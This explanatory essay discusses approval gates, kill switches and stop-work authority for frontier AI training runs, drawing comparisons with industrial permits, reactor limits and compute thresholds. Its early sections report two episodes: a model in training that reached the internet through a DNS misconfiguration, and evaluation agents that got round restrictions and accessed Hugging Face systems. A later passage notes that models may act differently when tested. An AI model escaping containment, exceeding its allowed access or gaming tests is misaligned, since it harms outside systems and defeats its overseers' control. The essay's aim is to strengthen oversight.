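# Gating mechanisms and stop-work authority for high-risk AI training runs

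## What a frontier training run is and where it can be stopped

A training run is a continuous computing job, or a series of linked jobs, that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, and making one uses a very large number of specialised chips for months. A gate is a point the work may not pass until someone has recorded an approval. Stop-work authority, a term from dangerous industries such as construction and oil, is the recognised right to halt work without first getting permission. In AI, both ideas concern what a developer does before the public sees a model.

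### How a developer makes a frontier model

Training happens in a data centre, on accelerators, which are chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A fast network connects the chips so they can train one model together. Computation is counted in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. FLOP per second measures how fast the chips work, and total FLOP measures how much computation the run uses.

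A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. They start out random. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts the next piece of a text (or of other data). Software measures the error, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce it, adjusts every weight slightly, and goes on to the next batch of data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes pre-training as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, when a model acquires its basic capabilities.

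A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six FLOP per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The developer chooses the number of weights and the amount of data, so it knows roughly how much computation the run will take before training starts. It knows much less about what the finished model will be able to do, so it is easier to sort runs in advance by size than by danger.

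The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which training can resume. Developers need checkpoints anyway because hardware fails in any job of this size, so pausing a run is technically close to routine. The developer keeps everything up to the last checkpoint but loses the work done since then and the time the chips stand idle, which can be commercially painful.

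Pre-training produces a model that is good at prediction. Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains it to complete tasks. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, often with tools like a command line. A grader scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. An RL run therefore includes a great deal of inference, which is the production of output, and the model repeatedly acts on that output while training is still under way.

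The process ends with evaluation, in which evaluators test what the model can do and how it behaves; internal deployment, in which employees use it inside the company; and release, which gives outsiders access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups the whole process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. These stages can overlap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the evaluation organisation METR, found that developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Employees can also use an intermediate checkpoint while the run that produced it continues.

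### Which danger belongs to which stage

During pre-training, the model makes predictions and software scores them. It has no tools and nothing to act on. The main danger at this point is theft, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared contain commitments on securing weights. UA.News reports that Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to guard against theft. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog techtrenches.dev, says Anthropic's share prospectus told investors that the company had delayed a pre-training run by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft. Delay is a sensible response because halting a run after a theft does not bring back the stolen copy, so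 the check has to happen before the weights are worth stealing.

RL brings a different danger, that an agent will act where it should not. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had considered frontier RL runs and internal deployments its highest-risk workloads, because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. A gate placed only at release would have come too late to prevent this. Business Today reports in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes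 later, while the run was still going.

Evaluation carries the same danger, although it leaves the weights unchanged. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and then accessed systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as CIOL recounts in *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A rule that only allowed someone to halt training would not have covered that episode, so stop-work authority has to cover the tests around a run as well as the run itself.

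A model can reach more valuable systems once the company starts using it internally. OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Testing before deployment gives incomplete protection. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and withdrew access.

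Internal use also lets a model help to build its successor. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait acts as a gate between the end of training and this one internal use. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, according to techtrenches.dev, and Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies.

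After release, the main worry is misuse, especially help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. A developer can still withdraw a model that it serves from its own machines, but not one whose weights it has published.

Company policies have paid more attention to this last stage than to the earlier ones. In December 2025, METR found safeguards for deployment in all twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The last count has since changed because Anthropic, one of the eight, rolled back its commitment to pause training in February 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). METR's tally covers written commitments and does not measure how often companies have acted on them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently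 minimise the associated risks before it is deployed. A model that reaches "Critical" capability needs them during development too, regardless of release plans.

### Licence, permit, stop-work authority and kill switch

People often treat these four as the same thing when they talk about "stopping" AI training. They serve different purposes, and a developer could have any one of them without the others.

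A licence is standing permission for a developer or facility to do a class of work. For example, a regulator might license a company to train models above a certain size for the next two years. The regulator is certifying that the company is fit to do such work, but a fit company can still propose a reckless run.

A permit approves one specified run, with conditions and an expiry date. The closest existing practice is internal to OpenAI. Raj (2026) writes in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job there that involves agentic inference (a model acting through tools) must have its own job ID and an approved safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. This practice differs from a full permit because OpenAI issues the approval to itself, and because the approved document may not be a true safety case.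 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, described true safety cases as an aspiration that the company was still building towards.

Stop-work authority is a right held by people. OpenAI's monitoring procedure of August 2026 contains a limited version. When the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This follows the central principle of stop-work authority, which is to stop when in doubt. But the expectation applies only to those teams after that kind of alert, so it gives no authority to an engineer who is simply worried about a run.

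A kill switch is the technical means of carrying out a stop. OpenAI's *Control Room*, for example, is a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It refuses the job any further inference, though CIOL points out that the underlying research process may keep running. Refusing inference suits RL and evaluation, which cannot proceed without model output. Ordinary pre-training computes corrections to the weights from stored data and hardly depends on inference, so it would presumably need a different kind of switch.

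The authority to stop a training run and the technical ability to do so can easily belong to different people. A safety officer who has full authority but cannot halt the run directly has to phone whoever operates the cluster and rely on them to answer. An engineer who can halt it but has no recognised authority may hesitate, knowing how much an idle data centre costs.

### A hypothetical run to calculate on

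Arguments about gates often depend on quantities, such as how much computation a threshold covers or how much a one-day halt costs. The single hypothetical run described below keeps those quantities comparable.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 |
| Peak speed of each | 10^15 FLOP per second |
| Utilisation | 40% |
| Duration | 90 days |

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The cluster's peak speed is 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP per second, so 40% utilisation gives 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

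By the rule of thumb above, that would be enough to pre-train a model with a trillion weights on about 52 trillion tokens. The run performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP per day, or about 1.4 × 10^23 per hour. The example assumes constant speed and no breakdowns, so it overstates what a real cluster would achieve.

Its scale is plausible, perhaps a little modest. Members of a research group that considers a global training pause feasible estimate in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that going significantly beyond current frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years.

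The example also shows where total FLOP stops being a useful measure. Suppose that OpenAI's time limits applied to this run: up to 30 minutes from detection to alert, 30 minutes for the teams to decide, and 35 seconds for the switch. The run would continue for about an hour and do less than 0.05% of its total computation. That would add a negligible amount to the model's capabilities, but an hour may be enough for an agent that has already escaped its sandbox to do harm. By OpenAI's own reckoning, stopping within an hour would have been soon enough in July. When the company replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, Business Today reports. That is only one case, and OpenAI already knew the outcome when it ran the replay.

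### Why the matter became practical in 2026

Until 2026, halting a frontier run was mostly a clause in company policies. That year OpenAI paused RL training in August and the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run from November until January at the earliest. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that government should legally be able to block dangerous deployments, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By the end of November he had suggested the same for training, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which relays another Axios report. OpenAI's proposals were milder. Its global affairs chief called for mandatory national rules based on capability in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy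 window is open. We need to act*, and its two top executives, in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed shared standards requiring a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. These proposals stop short of a general halt, which Amodei (2026) calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they bind. techtrenches.dev objected that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that its pause took place, because outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the new one.

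Controlling a run like the hypothetical one takes several steps, which must happen in order. Somebody must first classify the run while it is still a plan with an estimated FLOP count, then authorise it on stated conditions and monitor whether those conditions hold during training. If they fail, somebody must stop the run and later judge whether the cause has been dealt with well enough to restart it. For each step, it must be clear who decides: the staff, the board, an outside evaluator, a government, or several governments together.

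## Permits and stop-work rules in dangerous industries, and how compute differs

Oil platforms, nuclear sites and mines have had rules for approving and stopping dangerous work for decades, and proposals for AI often start from them. A borrowed rule is only useful if AI developers also adopt what made it work. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make this point in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* about safety cases, which researchers recommend for frontier AI largely because dangerous industries have used them successfully. They argue that this record no longer supports the recommendation if AI developers use the name without the techniques. Permits and stop-work rights deserve the same test, starting with what each rule does in its original industry and how it has failed there.

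### Permit-to-work and the Piper Alpha fire

A permit-to-work is a signed form that allows named people to do one dangerous job, in one place, for a limited time. Plants use permits for jobs such as welding near flammable gas or opening a pipe that normally holds pressure. The standard British account is *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005), which the national workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote for the petroleum, chemical and allied industries.

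On a typical permit form, the issuer, who is responsible for the plant, identifies the equipment and describes the job and its limits. The issuer also lists the hazards and precautions, such as valves locked shut, and signs to confirm that the precautions are in place. The acceptor, who leads the job, signs to confirm that the crew understands them. The permit has an expiry time. If the job outlasts the shift, the incoming shift checks the plant again and signs for a new period. When the crew finishes, the acceptor signs to hand the equipment back, and the issuer signs that it is ready for testing. The permit closes once the equipment is back in service.

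Most of the benefit of a permit comes from making two people who know different things talk before anyone restores pressure or power. The regulator HSE cautions in *Why are permit to work systems important?* that a permit does not by itself make a job safe, and tells operators to leave unfinished work in a safe state. If every crew wants a permit at the start of the shift, one authoriser has to sign many at once, so HSE advises plants to spread the jobs out or provide more authorisers at busy times.

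Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, had a permit system when it exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Two pumps, A and B, pushed condensate, a light liquid separated from the gas, into the oil pipeline to shore. That day fitters had removed a safety valve from pump A to have it recertified. The pump was also due for a general overhaul, which had not begun. Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), a chemical engineers' journal on accidents, reports that each job had its own permit. The valve came back from the workshop, but the fitters had no lifting equipment to hoist it into place, so it stayed off, with a metal plate called a blind flange over the open pipe.

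In the evening pump B stopped and would not restart. The night crew knew that the overhaul had not started, so pump A looked available. Lord Cullen, who chaired the public inquiry, believed that the staff who tried to restart the pump did not know the valve was missing, according to a House of Commons speech (Hansard, 1990). They could not easily have seen the gap, because the plate was not readily visible from the pump, according to AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history*. Loss Prevention Bulletin reports that the inquiry judged the most likely cause of the first explosion to be a leak of as little as 30 kilograms of condensate over thirty seconds.

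The forms had been filled in, but the system failed in the link between two permits on one machine and in the handover between shifts. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake, for example by separately approving an RL run and an evaluation of one of its checkpoints, with neither approver aware of the other job.

The crew also had a strong reason to get a pump going. Piper Alpha processed gas from two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, and without the pumps all three would have had to shut down, as Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains. After the explosion, Tartan and Claymore went on producing for a time, and the pressure of their oil in the shared pipeline helped feed the fire on Piper. About twenty minutes in, the gas pipeline from Tartan burst and the fire grew enormously. The managers of both platforms could have shut down at once, but a shutdown was expensive,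 they had little preparation for an emergency on another platform, and they looked to the company onshore for a decision. Cullen criticised the delay.

Cullen did not put all of this down to the permit system. 

His recommendations, which the government accepted, went well beyond permits and included a safety case for every offshore installation.

### The worker's right to stop

The US Department of Energy hires contractors to run its nuclear weapons plants and national laboratories. Its rule for them in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), gives workers two rights that they can use without reprisal. Workers may decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm to them and that there is no time to go through normal reporting. They may also stop work if they discover that employees face imminently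 dangerous conditions "or other serious hazards".

The right to stop is the wider of these, but the worker must use it in a "justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the procedures in the contractor's safety programme. The contractor writes that programme, so the employer partly defines the limits of a right that workers hold against it. The department has to approve the programme, but if it does not respond within 90 days, the programme counts as approved.

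In January 2026 the Department of Energy proposed loosening the rule to speed up advanced reactors (*Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing*, 2026). Contractors under its Office of Nuclear Energy would no longer need a structured approach to areas such as construction safety, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists. The text in force on 13 July 2026 still contained both worker rights, but the proposal shows that a government that wants a technology quickly may relax the rules around it.

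Workers who have the right to stop a job may not use it. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping a job. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and concluded that stopping depends on the circumstances around the decision as well as on the individual's willingness. Workers worried about others' reactions, their credibility and their jobs, and they disagreed about what was risky. Visible support from managers and teammates helped, as did a written policy that workers could point to as the reason for stopping.

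For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) watched people at work instead of asking them about it afterwards. Over three months, one of them rode along with six repair crews at a water company. The crews stopped work very often. Workers who drove out alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, usually because another crew had better tools or more people. They saw this as ordinary good work and hardly thought of it as a safety decision, and nobody asked them to justify it.

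Safety checklists, by contrast, almost never stopped a job. In all but one of the crews, workers said that some checklist items were impossible to satisfy, but they carried on because the next crew would have met the same obstacle. The researcher saw only one crew stop, on a job inside a rail corridor that required a rail observer. It stopped because the company could arrange an observer, which would make the job safer.

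The study covered one company and counted any job that a crew did not finish as first assigned. That includes many handovers in which nobody was in danger, so the study is weaker evidence about workers who have to defy a manager over a serious hazard. Its explanation that people stop readily when stopping leads to a better way of doing the job is still convincing. Havinga and colleagues also observed that crews kept going when a job was urgent and no replacement crew was free.

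A frontier training run is close to that unfavourable case. No second crew with a better cluster can take over, and an engineer with doubts can only let the run continue or idle the whole cluster. If the water company's experience carries over, a developer would get more use out of a stop right by preparing an intermediate option, such as moving an RL job to an environment with no outside connections while someone investigates. Training people to be assertive looks less promising. Airlines tried it, and Havinga and colleagues note that some courses made trainees more willing to challenge superiors in exercises, but studies of crew training as a whole have not found that it improves safety.

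### Reactor limits that start a clock

Nuclear regulation relies less on individual courage. An American reactor's operating licence includes technical specifications, which list the conditions that must hold while the reactor runs. For each condition, they also set how long the operators have to repair a fault and what they must do if they don't repair it in time.

A nuclear reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel, so it has backup diesel generators, commonly two. Under the standard specifications for one common type of American plant, operators generally have 72 hours to fix a generator that is out of order. If they fail, they then have six hours to take the reactor out of power operation and 36 hours to bring it to a cold shutdown. If the specifications do not cover a combination of faults, operators must begin preparing a shutdown within one hour.

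The limit applies when a backup generator breaks, even though the breakdown itself harms nobody and the reactor may be running perfectly, because the plant has lost part of its margin for error. The operators do not have to persuade anyone that the danger is real, because engineers and regulators settled that question years earlier, when no immediate output was at stake.

The deadlines are fairly generous because shutting down a reactor is itself a delicate operation. The fuel keeps producing heat afterwards, at first about 6 or 7 percent of full power, and operators have to keep removing it. An instant shutdown for every fault could create more risk than it avoided.

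Such a limit only works if someone can tell that the plant has crossed it. The specifications forbid any leak through the wall of the reactor's pressure vessel. In 2002, inspectors at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had corroded a large cavity in the vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The operators had run the plant in that condition without knowing it. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, then let it run until February. The commission's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced this decision.

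### Inspectors who can close a mine

American mine inspectors can stop work on their own authority. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger determines how much of the mine it affects and orders the operator to withdraw everyone from that area, except people needed to deal with the danger. The order stands until an inspector finds that the danger is gone. The mine's owner can contest the order only after it takes effect.

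Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which covers most other private workplaces, cannot do this. If they find an imminent danger and the employer refuses to act, they warn the workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. The court can move quickly and may grant a short restraining order before hearing the employer, but a judge has to be persuaded before the work stops. Britain uses the mining approach for workplaces in general. An HSE inspector can issue a prohibition notice with immediate effect, and an appeal does not suspend it unless the tribunal agrees.

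The Secretary of Energy has a similar power over the department's contractors and can order a work stoppage for a situation that violates a requirement or only "potentially violates" one. The order takes effect immediately unless it specifies another date. The contractor has 15 days to ask for a change and must comply in the meantime unless the Secretary suspends the order. The department can also cut contractors' fees, because they work on government sites under government contracts. A government doesn't have that leverage over a private developer training a model in its own data centre.

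The power to close a workplace does not guarantee its safety. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Inspectors had issued dozens of withdrawal orders there during the previous year. Each time, the operator fixed the particular fault and resumed production without much changing how it ran the mine. An inspector who can only judge the fault at hand may keep approving restarts at a company that should lose its licence.

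### What changes when the hazard is a training run

A training run can pause without physical danger and resume from a checkpoint, so the main reason for a reactor's generous deadlines does not apply. If monitoring of the hypothetical 90-day run failed and the developer had 72 hours to repair it, as with the diesel generator, the run would perform about 10^25 FLOP, a thirtieth of its total, without supervision. It would be reasonable to stop within minutes and on weaker evidence, since a false alarm costs money but does not put anyone in danger. However, an RL agent with access to live systems may be halfway through changing something, so HSE's advice about leaving unfinished work in a safe state still applies. Because resuming is easy, developers may also be tempted to restart too soon, so a restart needs its own approval.

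Isolating a pump and draining its pipe ends the danger from that pump, but halting a training run leaves its weights in every checkpoint, where a thief can still copy them. A permit system for training therefore has to lock the checkpoint files, as an industrial one locks valves, and whoever closes the permit has to account for every copy, including any that employees are already using. The Piper Alpha fire showed the same need to extend controls to connected work. However, nobody can inspect a disk and certify that no copy exists elsewhere. Industrial permits offer little help with this problem because they are designed to prevent accidents, not theft. Feakins and colleagues observe that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and that moving from one to the other is difficult in practice.

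The Department of Energy's rule ranks ways of controlling a hazard. Contractors should first eliminate the hazard or substitute something safer where they can, then use engineering controls, then work practices and administrative controls, and finally protective equipment. Permits and stop-work rights are administrative controls, so they rank below engineering controls. Applied to a training run, the ranking would put declining to train a dangerous ability ahead of isolating the cluster, and both ahead of requiring a signed form.

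Quantity is a poorer guide to danger for computation than for chemicals. American process-safety rules apply to a plant that holds 1,500 pounds of chlorine, and a pound of chlorine is as poisonous today as it was thirty years ago. The same 10^26 FLOP produces a more capable model each year as training methods improve, and a small RL run on a strong model may add an ability that the larger run did not. Quantity is an imperfect guide in industry too. The leak that started the Piper Alpha disaster was about 30 kilograms, and the damage came from everything connected to it. A FLOP threshold can still identify runs that deserve closer review, but it has to come down over time or be combined with capability tests.

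Nobody in a data centre can see that a model has learned to help with a cyberattack. Radiation and carbon monoxide are invisible too, and industry detects them with instruments and agreed alarm levels, but a model's capabilities are harder to measure. A gas detector measures the gas itself, and a technician can calibrate it against a known sample. A capability test samples a model's behaviour on chosen tasks, and a low score may only mean that the testers used poor prompts or gave the model too little time. A stop rule for AI should therefore treat a missing or inadequate test as a fault in its own right, as the reactor's specifications treat a broken generator, so that a developer cannot avoid a stop by testing poorly or not at all.

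The people endangered by an AI training run are mostly far away from it. Miners and platform crews risk their own lives, which gives them a reason to stop work and moral standing when they do. The Department of Energy's wording reflects this, allowing workers to stop when they discover hazards to employees. Read literally, it would not cover an engineer who believed that a model could help somebody release a pathogen in another country, so the trigger for AI would have to include serious harm to anyone. Even this broader right would not give engineers a motive to use it, since those who stop a run may lose bonuses or share value and gain no personal protection. It therefore makes sense to give some of the stopping power to people who answer to the public.

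A mine inspector's withdrawal order protects miners by removing them from the danger. This method doesn't work for a training run because the harm can occur far from the data centre. Evacuating the staff would protect no one and could leave the run going unsupervised. An equivalent order has to stop the computation and cut the model's connections.

Unlike steel, a model may behave differently when someone is testing it, as some cars have. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel engines to recognise an emissions test and to run cleanly only during it. The European Union has since added tests on the open road. Engineers had written that deception into the software, where investigators could eventually find it. A language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, and this is hard to detect by reading the weights. Monitoring of real use,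 the counterpart of the road test, therefore has to continue after a model passes its evaluations.

Feakins and colleagues raise a related objection. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and testing is one step among many. A developer who clears a model because the tests found nothing is missing most of that case for safety. Feakins and colleagues are right that testing alone is weak evidence of safety. It is less certain that AI developers could supply the rest, because an aircraft engineer can calculate in advance how a wing will bend, and nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its training plan nearly as reliably.

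Compute gives regulators one advantage: they could know about the largest sites in advance, whereas inspectors don't have advance knowledge of many small dangerous workshops. If each of the hypothetical run's 100,000 chips draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs 150 megawatts. That requires large buildings and a grid connection or power plant, all visible long before training begins. The chip supply is also concentrated, since Nvidia designs most of the accelerators that developers buy for such work and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. The advantage is greatest for big pre-training runs. It shrinks for RL jobs that need fewer chips, and it disappears once somebody has copied the weights, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

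### Pathogen research as a test

Research on dangerous pathogens, which regulators have already handled, seems similar to AI in several ways. Scientists can put a virus in a freezer and take up the work again months later. A tiny sample can be more dangerous than a large vat of something else, and researchers cannot see the pathogen without instruments. Escaped pathogens can also infect people who had nothing to do with the work. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people in the area downwind. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, was a medical photographer who worked on the floor above a laboratory in Birmingham, England.

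Some viruses can now be rebuilt from their genetic sequences, which makes them more like computer files. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially ordered pieces of DNA. Destroying the samples of a virus therefore no longer removes the hazard if its sequence is public. AI poses the same sort of problem, but it is more severe because a copied model runs on any suitable computer, whereas making a virus from a sequence still takes skill and a laboratory.

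Biosecurity rules have adapted in ways that AI rules could copy. In the United States, a laboratory must register before it handles any quantity of a pathogen on a government list. Staff with access need federal security clearance, and the laboratory must report any theft or loss. These rules depend on what the hazard is and who holds it, which seems a better pattern for model weights than a threshold based on quantity.

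Experiments that might create something not yet on any list are harder to regulate. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in certain ways, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review for work that officials could reasonably anticipate would produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Reviewers had to judge a result before it existed, much as anyone authorising a training run must judge abilities the model does not yet have. The pause applied only to federally funded research. Frontier training is almost entirely private, so a pause limited to federal funding would miss nearly all of it.

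The pathogen comparison therefore holds except that AI models might behave deceptively under test and large clusters are easier to find. Animal experiments can mislead about what a virus will do in people, but a virus does not act harmless because someone is examining it, as a model might. Regulators would therefore find it harder to assess what a training run had produced. They would find the run itself easier to locate, since a pathogen laboratory can fit on one floor of an ordinary building.

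### Which rules carry over

Several industrial rules can apply to training runs without real change. An approval should cover one defined job and expire, and at a shift change the outgoing and incoming staff should both sign for what is handed over. Staff who stop work in good faith should be protected from reprisal. An official stop order should take effect before any appeal is heard, as it does in mines, because an agent that has escaped its restrictions can do a lot of damage before the hearing. As with reactors, a run should stop when a safeguard fails, without anyone first having to prove that the model is dangerous.

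Other rules would work only with changes. Reactor deadlines have to shrink from days to minutes or hours. A worker's authority to stop work has to cover harm to outsiders, and an alert or a missing test has to be sufficient grounds for using it. The procedure for closing a permit has to cover custody of the weights. Inspectors would need access to test results and logs, since they would learn almost nothing by walking through the building. Penalties also have to increase. The Department of Energy can fine a contractor up to $121,876 for each day of a continuing violation, but 100,000 chips at only a dollar an hour each cost $2.4 million a day, so a developer could treat the fine as a small surcharge on the run.

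A few of these rules don't work at all for AI training runs. Withdrawing people from the site protects nobody, and a fixed quantity threshold stops being a useful measure of risk as methods improve. Treating 90 days of silence as approval is tolerable for a workplace safety programme that the department can correct later, but it would be reckless for a training run, because the hypothetical run would finish in 90 days.

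## Sorting runs into risk tiers

Before a training run starts, it can be sorted only by its plan, and total FLOP is easier to estimate from a plan than the model's abilities are. Laws and treaty proposals therefore tend to start from compute, while developers' own policies start from capabilities.

### Counting FLOP

A reviewer can calculate a training run's compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time, or from the model, by counting six FLOP per weight per token. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition each weight performs when the model makes a prediction, and about four more go to working out how to correct the weights.

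For the hypothetical 90-day run, both methods give about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Comparing them is a useful check. If an auditor found that the chips had done twice the work the model accounts for, the developer might have repeated part of the run after a failure or used the cluster for something outside the plan.

Both methods can produce wrong estimates. Chips are typically about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the developer needs to specify which format it will use for a peak speed to be useful. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. A model with a trillion weights that uses a tenth of them at a time needs a tenth of the FLOP of one that uses them all, so it could belong one tier lower than its size suggests.

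The hypothetical cluster does about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The run passes 10^25 FLOP after about 2.9 days and 10^26 after about 29, with two months still to go. The plan shows both crossings in advance, so a regulator can hear about the run before it starts instead of at the lower threshold, when training is already under way.

### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that the European Commission can also designate a model by its own decision. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and also covered data centres with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

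California kept the 10^26 figure in its Transparency in Frontier AI Act. New York's legislature used the same figure in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, for models whose compute cost more than $100 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

The tenfold difference between Europe's and California's thresholds matters a good deal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above Europe's threshold but below California's. The hypothetical cluster could do that much computation in under six days.

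Proposals for international agreements vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight of them and finds that four specify compute thresholds. A developer needs a licence or has to accept monitoring to train above a "regulated" level, and nobody may train above a "prohibited" level.

| Proposal | Regulated, total FLOP | Prohibited, total FLOP | Regulated speed | Prohibited speed |
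|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10^25 | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | 16 H100 chips | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |

Scher and colleagues add a separate prohibition on post-training (RL and other training after the first stage) above 10^23 FLOP.

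Scher's proposal would require monitoring of the hypothetical run after about four minutes and make it illegal after about seven hours. Al Ramiah's would make it illegal on the third day. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would allow the run's total compute, but it would break Miotti's speed limit from the start because the cluster works at 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Whether it would break Aguirre's speed limit depends on whether peak or achieved speed counts, because the cluster's peak speed is exactly at the limit and its achieved speed is well below it.

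Under a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP per second, a developer would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which is long enough for an inspector to notice. With a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, reaching the same total would take 116 days.

The compute totals at which the proposals would prohibit training differ by a factor of a thousand, and the lowest is a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. The proposals rest on different guesses about how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, so more careful arithmetic would not close the gap. That amount also changes as methods improve.

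### How compute puts runs in the wrong tier

RL on an existing model is the most important case. Suppose a developer takes the model from the hypothetical run and trains it on hacking tasks, using 10,000 chips for 20 days. At the same speed per chip and the same utilisation, the RL run uses about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over 2% of what pre-training used. On its own, the run is below every legal threshold, but it may give the model its most worrying ability.

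Caputo argued in January 2025 that frontier AI laws assumed a link between pre-training scale and capability just as companies were turning to "reasoning" instead. OpenAI's later figures mostly support his argument for the period he was writing about. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little change in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all the progress in between came from post-training. But pre-training has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so a law that ignored it would now miss those gains.

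Developers can avoid the cost of a large run through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's skill. Distilling into a model of 50 billion weights with 5 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. New York's 2025 text addressed this by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

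Better algorithms also gradually reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If it fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require about 10^25 in two years, and a run that produced it would fall below a fixed threshold of 10^26.

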